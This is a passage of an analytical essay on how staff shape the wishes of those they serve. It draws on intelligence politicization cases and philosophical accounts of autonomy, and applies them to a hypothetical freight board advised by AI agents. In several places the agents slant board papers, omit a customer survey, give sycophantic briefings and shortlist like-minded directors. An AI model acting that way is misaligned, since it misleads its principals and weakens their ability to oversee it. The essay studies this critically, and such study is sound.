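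There is also good evidence that appointees can redirect agencies. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, followed the output of seven US agencies over time and found that all seven responded to political control. Appointments were the most important instrument, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganizations.

This is strong evidence against the view that career officials always win, but output figures don't show whether the appointee's wishes changed too. Suppose a new agency head wants to cut inspections from 100 a month to 40. A year later the agency carries out 70, and he is satisfied. The figures show a large drop after his appointment, but half of the original gap closed because he changed his mind.

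According to Wikisum's notes on Wood's 1988 study of clean-air enforcement, Ronald Reagan's assault on the Environmental Protection Agency reduced regulation only for a while. A later recovery in enforcement would not show that the staff had changed the views of the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, because she resigned in 1983 after a clash with Congress.

An appointee may also side with an agency without changing his mind. *Allies and Adversaries* uses a formal model of appointees caught between the executive and Congress, and traces "going native" to officials who care about policy for its own sake and work inside a hierarchy. Patterns in government audit reports fit the model. An appointee who needs his staff's cooperation might reasonably concede some questions to get it, while keeping his own views.

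There is better evidence that appointees can influence agencies than that agencies change what appointees want, partly because agencies' output is much easier to measure than appointees' wishes.

### Politicization in two directions

Politicizing intelligence means bending an assessment to suit a policy. Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, told CIA staff in his speech *Guarding Against Politicization* (1992) that at its core it is deliberately distorting analysis to favour a preferred line, whatever the evidence.

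Both analysts and policymakers can distort intelligence. War on the Rocks summarizes a list by the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, in which analysts alter their assessments to support a policy, or policymakers use procedures to influence them. Analysts may also soften their conclusions after repeated bad reactions, and policymakers may pick whichever assessment they like best.

*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) gives an example of staff distorting what a president hears. Curlee was a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005. A general who was due to speak to the president within the hour sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the edited version.

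Gates faced accusations of slanting analysis when the Senate considered his nomination in 1991. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* recounts evidence against the charge, including CIA reports during the Reagan years that Soviet military spending was levelling off and that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be the first to use chemical weapons in a war with NATO. Neither conclusion suited the administration. These reports show that unwelcome findings could reach policymakers, but they don't show how many other findings managers had softened or held back.

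Curlee distinguishes four ways in which leaders put pressure on intelligence.

| Form | What leaders do | Her example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | Demand a different conclusion, or appoint someone who will supply it | General Westmoreland's lower estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam, 1967 |
| Indirect politicization | Signal the answer they want through repeated requests, choice of questions and access | Estimates of Soviet strategic weapons in the 1970s |
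| Cherry-picking | Leave the analysis alone but promote reports that suit them | A Pentagon office that passed on raw reports about Iraq, 2002–2003 |
| Retaliation | Punish analysts for their conclusions | Loss of security clearances since 2025 |

Direct manipulation is the easiest to recognize because it leaves traces. Indirect pressure is probably the hardest to prove, and Curlee points out that analysts who give in to it can tell themselves they were persuaded. The freight directors who changed their minds after two years of papers would also say they were persuaded.

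### Kent, Gates and Rovner

Intelligence officers have long disagreed about how close analysts should be to the people they brief. Sherman Kent, whom Curlee calls the founder of modern US analysis, held that analysts must keep their distance to stay objective. Gates warned that policymakers would not read analysis that was detached from the questions they faced. Their disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Kent also accepted that analysts need some guidance from policymakers.

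An invented example shows why neither position is obviously right. Suppose a policymaker who relies on her own judgment makes the right decision 60% of the time. Distant analysts are right 90% of the time, but she follows them in only three decisions out of ten. Close analysts are right 70% of the time, and she follows them in eight out of ten. Her overall success rate is then

$$0.3(0.9)+0.7(0.6)=0.69 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.8(0.7)+0.2(0.6)=0.68.$$

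She does almost equally well with either. But an auditor would learn much more from her decision to follow the distant analysts, because their advice is more likely to be right and less likely to repeat her own opinion.

Joshua Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts* (2011) examines when leaders press intelligence agencies for support. As Curlee describes his argument, politicization usually begins outside the agencies, when a leader oversells a policy, stakes his credibility on a threat, and then needs the analysis to match what he has told the public.

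If Rovner is right, leaders apply the most pressure when they least want to learn anything. For example, the chair of the freight company might tell investors that closing depots will restore its profits, then ask the agents to make the case. Their paper can help her defend the decision, but neither she nor an auditor should treat it as a reason for the decision.

Some accusations of politicization are themselves political. Curlee cites Richard Betts, who observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of it when they merely disagree. A leader who asks analysts to reconsider an assessment may have spotted a mistake.

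### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, as Americans debated war with Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The agencies completed the estimate in about three weeks. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report, notes that they had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Their last comprehensive assessment of the subject was from December 2000.

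The estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not find the evidence for a comprehensive nuclear programme compelling. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

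Even without political pressure, the analysts had a reason to overestimate Iraq's weapons programmes. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had discovered how much Iraq was hiding. In 2002 the analysts wrote that they were probably seeing only part of the programmes because of Iraq's efforts at denial and deception. This suspicion was reasonable, but it let them treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment rather than as a point in Iraq's favour.

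The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the intelligence agencies' major judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had such weapons. The committee found no evidence that officials had tried to "coerce, influence or pressure analysts" to change their judgments (PBS, 2004).

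A commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reached similar conclusions in 2005. It found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence of political pressure, but acknowledged that analysts worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

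The commission also criticised the president's daily briefings, which were more alarmist than the estimate. By repeating material from a few sources, they gave the impression of many separate reports, and their headlines seemed designed to keep the president's interest. On this account, the agencies influenced the president as well as responding to him, though they had no plan to change his policy.

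The committee's members disagreed about pressure, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, said the committee's report did not fully explain the intense pressure on officials who had to make judgments after their leaders had forcefully stated conclusions in public. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, saw no evidence of undue pressure on any analyst.

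Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) stresses the timing of the changes in the assessments. It excerpts a January 2004 report saying that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers. In a Carnegie Endowment statement (2004), its president, Jessica Mathews, asked how else anyone could explain the changes of 2002, all of which made the threat look worse. She pointed to senior officials' demands for raw intelligence and to a separate intelligence cell in the Pentagon.

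The inquiries and their critics were partly looking for different kinds of pressure. If a superior had ordered many analysts to change their conclusions, some would probably have said so. Their silence is therefore good evidence against such orders, but much weaker evidence against indirect pressure, which analysts may not notice. The critics' evidence has a weakness too, because false information could also have made the assessments more alarming. The agencies relied on fabricated reports from a source code-named Curveball, and most of them misread Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. Intelligence services in some countries that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had banned weapons. I think mistaken assumptions and bad sources explain most of the error, and the political climate may explain why so few people questioned it.

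The estimate probably did little to shape the leading officials' beliefs. *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, in Arms Control Today, notes that Vice President Cheney asserted that Iraq had chemical weapons and was developing nuclear ones before the analysts had finished. *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, also in Arms Control Today, reports that the Senate committee's second inquiry concluded that several of the administration's claims went beyond the intelligence available at the time.

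Congress depended on the estimate more. Rockefeller said in 2004 that Congress would not have authorized the war with 75 votes if it had known at the time of the vote what it knew by 2004. Congress had the authority to endorse the war and genuinely did so, but the votes of legislators who relied on the estimate were poor evidence of what they would have wanted with accurate information.

### The National Intelligence Council since 2025

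After the intelligence failures over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and over Iraq, Congress tried to protect analysts with a 2004 law. The law requires finished intelligence to be objective and independent of political considerations, according to Zulauf's *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. It also gives analysts in the office of the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US agencies, someone to approach about bias or politicization. The same office houses the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the agencies as a group.

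Early in 2025 the Trump White House asked the council whether Venezuela's government controlled Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. The council concluded on 26 February that it did not. On 15 March President Trump nevertheless declared that the gang was acting at the government's direction, and used a 1798 law to deport people accused of belonging to it.

The New York Times disclosed the council's assessment five days later. Joe Kent, chief of staff to the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, then told the council to rethink it. Savage, Barnes and Haberman later reported in the Times that Kent had asked in a 3 April email for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. His defenders said he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew. The council's acting head, Michael Collins, accepted some edits, and Kent reportedly liked the result.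 But the final memo of 7 April still contradicted the president's claim.

CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* points out that officials often ask analysts to revisit a conclusion, and that interviews with detained migrants could have justified a review. The FBI gave those interviews more credence than other agencies did, and partly dissented from the memo. A review becomes politicization when officials press for a particular answer. Kent's stated concern about how others might use the document makes it harder to accept that the request was for an ordinary review.

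In May, a week after the memo became public, Gabbard fired Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. According to AP, her office said the two opposed the president, but it gave no examples. It described the firings as part of an effort to end the politicization of intelligence. In June, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Gabbard was tightening her control over assessments.

The CIA later retracted or revised 19 older reports. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, the agency said it did so to remove bias, but several former officials questioned that reason after reading the three reports the agency published in redacted form.

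Gabbard left office in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, took over temporarily. By then about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their posts, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton, who has long wanted a smaller office, denied that there were mass firings and said many career officers were returning to their home agencies. In July, the newspaper's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that the director's office had shrunk from about 2,000 people in January 2025 to little more than half that.

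Cuts to a large office do not by themselves show that leaders want to control its conclusions. An annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman provides more direct evidence. The Atlantic, citing people familiar with the results, reported that significantly more employees were worried about political influence on analysis than before Trump's return to office (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, 2026). The survey was voluntary, and it is not clear how many people answered.

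The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as permanent director in late July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*). By November he was asking some former staff to return (Political Wire, 2026, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*). That month, Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025 and had only recently resumed work on some of them. The Jerusalem Post carried the same story as *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*. In it, two former officials and a current one said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views. The CIA replied that it participates fully in the joint process.

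Curlee goes further and blames the punishment of analysts for the White House's apparent surprise at Iran's conduct in the 2026 war. She has inside knowledge, but she is not a neutral witness, because she says the administration fired her from the National Security Council for being transgender. Leaders can also be surprised by something their analysts told them about.

### How wishes come back as evidence

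These cases suggest a feedback loop. A leader makes clear what he believes. Analysts learn which reports will please him and which may get them fired, so they write more of the first kind. The leader becomes surer of his belief and states it more forcefully, which strengthens the signal to the analysts.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that a country is hiding a weapons programme. An agency free from pressure reports a programme 80% of the time if there is one, and 20% of the time if there isn't. Under pressure, those figures rise to 95% and 60%. The table shows how likely he should think a programme is after each kind of report.

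| Agency | After a report that there is a programme | After a report that there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pressure | 86% | 27% |
| Under pressure | 70% | 16% |

A leader who doesn't realize that he has put pressure on the agency will become 86% confident that a programme exists when the evidence justifies only 70%. If the pressure is so strong that the agency always reports a programme, its reports contain no information. But three such reports will still raise his confidence from 60% to 99% if he thinks they are independent and honest.

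An unwelcome report deserves more weight if the agency that wrote it was under pressure, because its authors had a reason not to write it. The Venezuela memo of April 2025 was informative for this reason. After the firings, a memo that supported the president would have been less informative than before, even if its authors were honest, because readers could not tell whether they were being honest.

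A principal's approval can therefore be circular even if the organization has no aims of its own. The freight board might mention twice that the depots look expensive, receive papers that dwell on their cost, and approve closures because of them. The agents' tendency toward sycophancy would make this more likely. An auditor who compared the papers with the board's wishes would find no discrepancy.

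### Human staff and AI staff

Boards that use AI agents resemble ministers in several ways. Both are part-time or temporary, know much less than their staff about most subjects, and can check only a small part of what they read. Both can also signal the answer they want without meaning to.

The comparison fails where government supplies other sources of information. The United States has several intelligence agencies with overlapping responsibilities. The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) argues that this ensures at least two sets of analysts, working in different organizations and reporting to different cabinet secretaries, examine any important issue. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented over Iraq, and the FBI dissented over Venezuela. Officials have also brought in outsiders, as the CIA did for the Team B exercise of 1976. The freight company's agents, however,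 may all be copies of one model. If so, asking a second agent is unlikely to reveal an error they share.

Overlapping agencies can still be wrong. Most were wrong about Iraq, partly because they relied on the same bad sources, but the dissents gave readers a reason to look more closely.

Human staff can also leak. The public learned within a week, through a leak to a newspaper, that the president's claim about Venezuela contradicted the council's assessment. Officials can resign and explain why, as former intelligence officers have done since 2025. Many of the council's staff were on loan from other agencies, so losing a post there did not always mean losing a career. An AI agent has no home agency and no profession outside the company. It might refuse a task or report a concern if its developer has trained it to do so, but the company usually decides who receives the report.

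Leaders can also change an AI workforce much faster than a human one. Firing two senior analysts might make thousands of others more careful, but slowly and unevenly. When a supplier retrains a model, every copy changes at once, and no former staff remain to describe how the old version would have answered.

AI agents have some advantages over human analysts. They have no salaries or pensions to protect, so a threat to their careers can't silence them as it may an analyst. A company can also keep the board's opinion of a plan from the agents that assess it, while a president who has given a public speech about a plan can hardly keep that opinion from the analysts.

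The pattern of turnover may also be reversed. In Heclo's Washington, the appointees come and go while the officials stay. The freight directors might serve for ten years while their supplier replaces the agents' model several times a year. Their longer service may not make them the more experienced side, because each new model can read every paper, minute and message in the company's files before its first meeting, and the directors will have forgotten most of them.

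## Testing whether an endorsement is the principal's own

A director who has forgotten most of the papers she read can still be certain that she wants eight depots closed. To judge how far to trust that certainty, an auditor needs a way to tell the director's own wishes from those the organization gave her. Philosophers discuss this problem as one of personal autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes that they agree on the standard threats to autonomy, such as brainwashing and addiction, but not on what makes them threats. They can't require that a person's own wishes be free of influence, because nobody has wishes like that.

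### Wanting the wish

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him. A willing addict is content with his craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do what he could to restore it if it weakened. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account, in which a desire is a person's own if she endorses having it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the example of a smoker who enjoys smoking but does not want to want to smoke. On this view, smoking is not part of his authentic self.

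An auditor can apply this test by asking the director, but someone can implant an endorsement as well as the wish being endorsed. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-level desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. If the auditor checks the director's endorsement by asking whether she endorses it, he then has to check that second endorsement the same way, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a wholehearted commitment ends the series, but a skilful brainwasher could instil a wholehearted commitment too.

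Checking that the principal's wishes fit together doesn't show whether they are her own. The philosopher John Christman points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that conditioning can leave a person with coherent desires, and that manipulators could shape an entire life this way.

### How the wish developed

Christman proposed looking at history instead. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which come to this:

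1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

To be "minimally rational," the principal only needs beliefs that don't plainly contradict each other and preferences that don't run in a circle. Christman avoided a stricter standard because he thought it would separate autonomy from real people's judgments.

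Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), shows why history seems to matter. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, has thought carefully about her life and values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Both women now hold and endorse the same values. A test that examines only their present minds must therefore have the same result for both, although most people would say that Beth's new values are not her own. Weimer (2009) notes in *Beyond History* that Frankfurt appears to accept that the two cases do not differ. Christman's conditions separate them, because Beth would have resisted if she had noticed what the brainwashers were doing.

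Mele argues against Christman that a good history may not be enough to make a desire a person's own. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so she can study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't stop. Her craving meets Christman's conditions, since she set out to develop it, yet she is now its victim. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality as well. That does not obviously help, because Alice's present judgment is sound but she can't act on it.

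Mele proposed adding the condition that a person must be able to shed a desire if she rationally judges that she should. Weimer replies with the example of another addict. She has the willpower and the medical help to quit, but the drug prevents her from ever seriously considering it. She meets Mele's condition but seems no freer than Alice. A director could be in a milder version of this position if she would change her mind given a reason to reconsider, but never finds one in her papers.

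In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele turned to a different idea, that a value is not a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and she is now practically unable to shed it. Mele later explained that being unable to shed a value roughly means being unable to get rid of it or weaken it much. Bypassing does not count if she arranged it herself. This account explains what is wrong with Beth's values, though Weimer objects that it doesn't show anything wrong with Alice's craving.

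The idea of bypassing is useful for assessing AI-run organizations because it does not require a manipulator. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses cases in which a force that is not an agent changes someone's values. However, *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that many everyday influences may bypass people's control, and that philosophers who use the idea need not excuse people for everything that results from those influences.

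### Whether she would disown it

Christman later asked how a person would react now if she knew the history, rather than whether she would have resisted at the time. *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* gives the example of a woman devoted to revolutionary activity who discovers that she is devoted only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disown her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt. The test concerns her attitude to the trait, not to its cause. Someone may think that her parents were too strict and still accept the person she became.

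A person is alienated from a trait, in this sense, if she feels constrained by it and wants to reject it. She can therefore have mixed feelings about a wish that is still her own. Her reflection must also be free of anything that guarantees its result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that left her unable to raise questions.

Beth is a hard case for this version. If she learned about the dean, she would judge the news by the values the brainwashers gave her, and might well be grateful. Weimer expects trouble with such cases because how the person would react depends on her present mind.

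In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) criticises the idea of alienation. Christman sometimes writes of "alienation" and sometimes "deep alienation". If only deep alienation counts, nearly everyone passes the test, including people with serious reservations about what they want. If any alienation counts, the test is as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to replace. It is also unclear whether the person has to reflect or whether an onlooker may work out what she would conclude.

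Quante would instead treat people as autonomous by default, until someone raises a specific challenge. This suits an auditor, who can't reasonably ask seven directors to prove that every vote is their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) likewise holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as having it. But the default is weak against well-hidden influence, which gives nobody grounds for a challenge.

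### Influence that has to stay hidden

In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn argues that an influence undermines autonomy if it works only while the person is unaware of it. Elster's fox, for example, could not go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less passes this test because she knows what she is doing.

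This also gives one way to separate manipulation from persuasion. A persuader offers reasons that the listener can examine, and those reasons should still carry weight once she knows what he is trying to do. Manipulation is harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main approaches, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Looking for secrecy works well for misdirection and framing, but it misses open pressure, such as a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone.

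People can also manipulate with true statements and good arguments. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a persuader who sincerely believes her conclusion, argues for it soundly, and leaves out a true fact because she fears it would mislead her listener. The freight company's agents would be doing the same if they left a survey of the customers who would lose service out of the board papers because they believed it would wrongly sway the directors against closures. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, provided the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. It fails what he calls a "sunlight test" because it can't work with the listener's understanding and consent.

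He allows that a persuader may put her best points first and run out of room. That excuse is weaker when communications are detailed or repeated, as quarterly board papers are. He also allows one-sidedness from people whose role is to advocate, such as politicians and salespeople, but a board does not normally expect it from its own staff.

Breakey's definition requires an intention to persuade. If the agents drop the survey because a summarizing step ranked it low, they have not manipulated anyone in his sense, though the directors still don't know about it. Colburn's test still applies, because it depends on whether the influence needs secrecy, whatever anyone intended.

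In the experiments on biased writing assistants, however, people moved toward the assistant's position even after the researchers had told them about the bias. Colburn's test seems to allow that influence. He could reply that these people knew the assistant was biased but could not see it changing their own views. An auditor would then have to decide how much a director must know before an influence counts as open.

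### Whether the wish answers to reasons

Other philosophers put less weight on where a wish came from and more on whether it would change if the reasons for it changed. Weimer gives the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly declared in 1521 that he could only stand by his views. The views were still his even though he could not give them up. But suppose he had already seen reliable evidence that a translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on. If his commitment had left him unable to take that evidence seriously, it would be doubtful whether he still governed his own views.

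A director need not respond perfectly to reasons to meet the standard. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen assumes that an autonomous agent must be at least moderately responsive to reasons, an idea that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the 1990s. In their account, a person must recognize reasons in an intelligible pattern and be able to act on at least some of them. An auditor could look for such a pattern by giving a director four versions of a paper on the same depot, in which it loses 300, 200, 100 or nothing a year. If she votes to close it in every version, the losses don't decide her vote. If she votes to close it only at 300 and 200, her vote follows the losses. If she votes to close it at 300 and 100 but keep it at 200, something other than the losses is affecting her vote.

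The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy distinguishes responding to the reasons that actually exist from responding to one's own reasoning. A director who reasons faultlessly from false traffic figures is responding to her own reasoning, but her vote is not based on the actual traffic.

The main objection to testing an endorsement against the reasons there are is that somebody must decide what counts as a reason. Suppose an auditor thinks customer hardship is a reason to keep a depot and the director disagrees. If he fails her endorsement on that ground, he is judging her values instead of testing whether they are her own. Weimer discusses a proposal by Richard Arneson that partly avoids this problem by letting the person decide how much contrary evidence would make her reconsider. She must also remain willing to review that threshold if surprising evidence calls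 it into question. For example, a freight board could record that it will reconsider depot closures if traffic recovers by a tenth. Weimer would drop the personal threshold and test directly whether unexpected evidence calls for a review, which again raises the question of who decides.

### The year-three vote

The tests give different results in an ordinary case of slanted briefing. Suppose Dunne is one of the six directors who voted to close eight depots. In year one, she wanted to keep them all because she thought the company belonged to its regions. For two years she read and thought about papers that listed the depots under "legacy costs", reported their losses accurately and left out the customer survey. She now wants the closures and is glad she has become more hard-headed.

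| Test | What is true of Dunne | Is the wish her own? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | She is glad to have the wish. | Yes |
| Resistance (Christman, 1991) | She would have objected in year one if she had noticed the slant. | No |
| Bypassing (Mele, 1995) | She weighed each paper and could still change her mind. | Yes |
| Alienation (Christman, later) | Told about the survey now, she shrugs. | Yes |
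| Hidden influence (Colburn) | The papers would not have changed her wishes if she had known what they left out. | No |
| Reasons | She would keep the depots if they made money, but not to spare customers hardship. | Depends on which reasons count |

The two versions of Christman's test give different results because Dunne has changed. The earlier version depends on how she would have reacted while her view was developing, and the later one on how she reacts now that it has settled. The later version is therefore easier to pass the more completely an influence has shaped her view.

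Mele's test may too easily count Dunne's endorsement as her own. He designed it for cases of brainwashing, and Dunne used her own judgment throughout. One could argue that withholding the survey bypassed her control over what she came to value, but then almost any selective briefing would do the same.

Dunne's endorsement could pass all six tests if she had changed her mind after reading the survey and visiting half-empty depots, and it would fail most of them if the agents had somehow rewired her values overnight. The tests give different results mainly when the papers she receives are accurate but leave something out, which is the kind of influence a board is most likely to encounter.

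### A history that the organization wrote

In the fullest version of Christman's later test, which Quante quotes, the person reflects on how her commitment arose, with that history "adequately described". Dunne can't remember two years of papers, so she asks the agents what changed her mind. They give her a list of eight papers, the losses each one reported, and the minutes of the meetings. Every entry is correct, but the survey is missing because it never went into a paper, and so are the plans the agents dropped before they began drafting. She concludes that the losses persuaded her and feels no urge to disown her view.

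The kidnapped revolutionary might at least recover her memory. Dunne has no memory of the survey to recover.

Christman excludes reflection under conditions that guarantee its result, and a record edited to reassure Dunne would be one such condition. But to discover the editing she needs another source, and if the agents wrote that one too, she has the same problem again. This regress is like the one in Frankfurt's test, but with documents instead of desires. It ends only at a source the organization did not write, such as notes Dunne made at the time or records an outsider keeps.

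Even with a complete record, reflecting on a wish can change it. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided to stay. He also cites Thomas Hardy's Jude, who reflects on his love for his cousin and mistakes it for friendly concern. If an auditor asks a director to justify her attachment to the regions, she may struggle to put it into words and may hold it less firmly afterwards.

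### A board whose members change

Philosophers wrote these tests for individuals, but in one way a board is easier to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy observes that it is easy to picture cabinet ministers dictating to a president, because they are separate decision makers with their own points of view. It is much harder to find such a division inside one mind. A board and its agents are also separate, so an auditor can examine what passes between them.

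Tests of history are harder to apply, because they need someone who was there throughout. Suppose five of the six directors who voted for closures joined after year one, from a shortlist the agents drew up, and all five had favoured closures throughout their careers. Their wishes are their own by every test in the table. Yet the board has reversed its position because of whom the agents shortlisted, and an auditor who tested the directors one at a time would miss this.

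He could instead try to test the board as a single body, by asking whether the year-one board would have objected to that method of recruitment. But a group can fail Christman's standard of minimal rationality even when each member meets it. The majority preferences of Ames, Brandt and Cole's committee formed a cycle, although each member's preferences were consistent. Alienation also has no obvious counterpart in a group, because it is partly a feeling, though a board can vote to repudiate an earlier decision.

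Responsiveness to reasons transfers best to boards, because an auditor can check whether a board's decision changes with the evidence, whoever the members are. The auditor should still look at individual votes, because evidence can change some directors' minds without changing the result.

### What an outsider can check

An auditor can check whether directors respond to reasons by varying the evidence they see and recording their votes, which doesn't require access to their thoughts. However, the auditor can test only the reasons he thinks of, and directors may vote differently if they know it is an exercise.

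He can also check part of Colburn's and Breakey's tests. The agents' working files, if complete, would show that the agents had the survey and left it out, but not whether Dunne would have changed her mind if she had seen it. Showing it to her now can't settle this, because she no longer cares much about what is in it. He might learn more by showing it to new directors who care about the regions, before they read the papers.

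To check for endorsement and alienation, the auditor depends on what the director tells him. Beth would sincerely give the same answers as Ann. The auditor can check part of Mele's test by finding out whether the director had a chance to weigh what she read, but whether she could shed a value may not become clear until she tries. Christman's 1991 test is the hardest to check, because it can depend on how the director's past self would have reacted to something she never noticed. The auditor could have asked Dunne in year one which kinds of influence she would object to, but only if he had foreseen the need.

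A failed test also doesn't show him what the director would otherwise have wanted. Suppose he finds that three of the six votes for closure were not the directors' own. If he sets those votes aside, the closures pass by three to one. If he counts them as votes to keep the depots, the closures fail by four to three. The tests give him no reason to do either, because they assess only whether a director's current wish is her own.

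## Holding principals to their earlier wishes

An auditor who has set aside some of the votes for closure still needs a baseline for judging the closures. He can use the freight board's year-one resolution, already in the minutes, which the directors passed before they read two years of papers about "legacy costs". Nothing the agents write later can change that resolution. But measuring drift against it can also hold people to wishes they would have outgrown, as Carroll and colleagues showed for AI systems scored by a person's first wishes.

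### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to shipwreck. He has his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax, and ignore him if he begs to be released. Deliberately limiting one's own later choices in this way is called precommitment, or self-binding.

In a 1956 article, the economist Robert Strotz showed that a person may abandon a plan that was best when she made it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a board counts immediate costs and benefits in full but future ones at half their value. In January it considers paying 6 in December for repairs that will save 10 the following year. The cost counts as 3 and the saving as 5, so the board approves. In December the cost counts as 6 and the saving still as 5, so the board cancels. It could have protected its plan in January by signing a contract with a heavy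 cancellation charge. If no such contract is available, Strotz advises choosing only among plans one will actually follow.

Jon Elster developed the idea in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he writes that people may want to guard against passion, a change of preferences, and two kinds of inconsistency over time. People can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, allow it only after a delay, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

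A freight board that feared its agents' influence would be guarding against a change in its own preferences, a harder task than Ulysses faced. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can judge by the ship's position, because the danger begins and ends at the Sirens' island. Board papers arrive every quarter, and nothing similar marks when the directors come under the agents' influence or escape it. The crew also couldn't hear the song, whereas the agents that would carry out the board's standing orders write the papers the board wants protection from.

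### Binding a group

Elster at first applied self-binding to whole democracies, which might use constitutions to protect themselves against their own impulses. Spinoza had applied the same idea to kings in the seventeenth century, in a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Spinoza treats fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are still obeying him.

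By 2000 Elster had largely changed his mind. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

If four of seven directors had passed the depot resolution with a ban on repeal, they would have bound the three who disagreed and every director who joined later. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why the US Constitution, ratified two centuries ago, should have such power over people today. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* adds that a people needs rules for making collective decisions before it can have a will that anyone could later betray. A board gets such rules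 from company law and its own articles, but those rules normally let it repeal an earlier board's resolutions.

### The patient's earlier self

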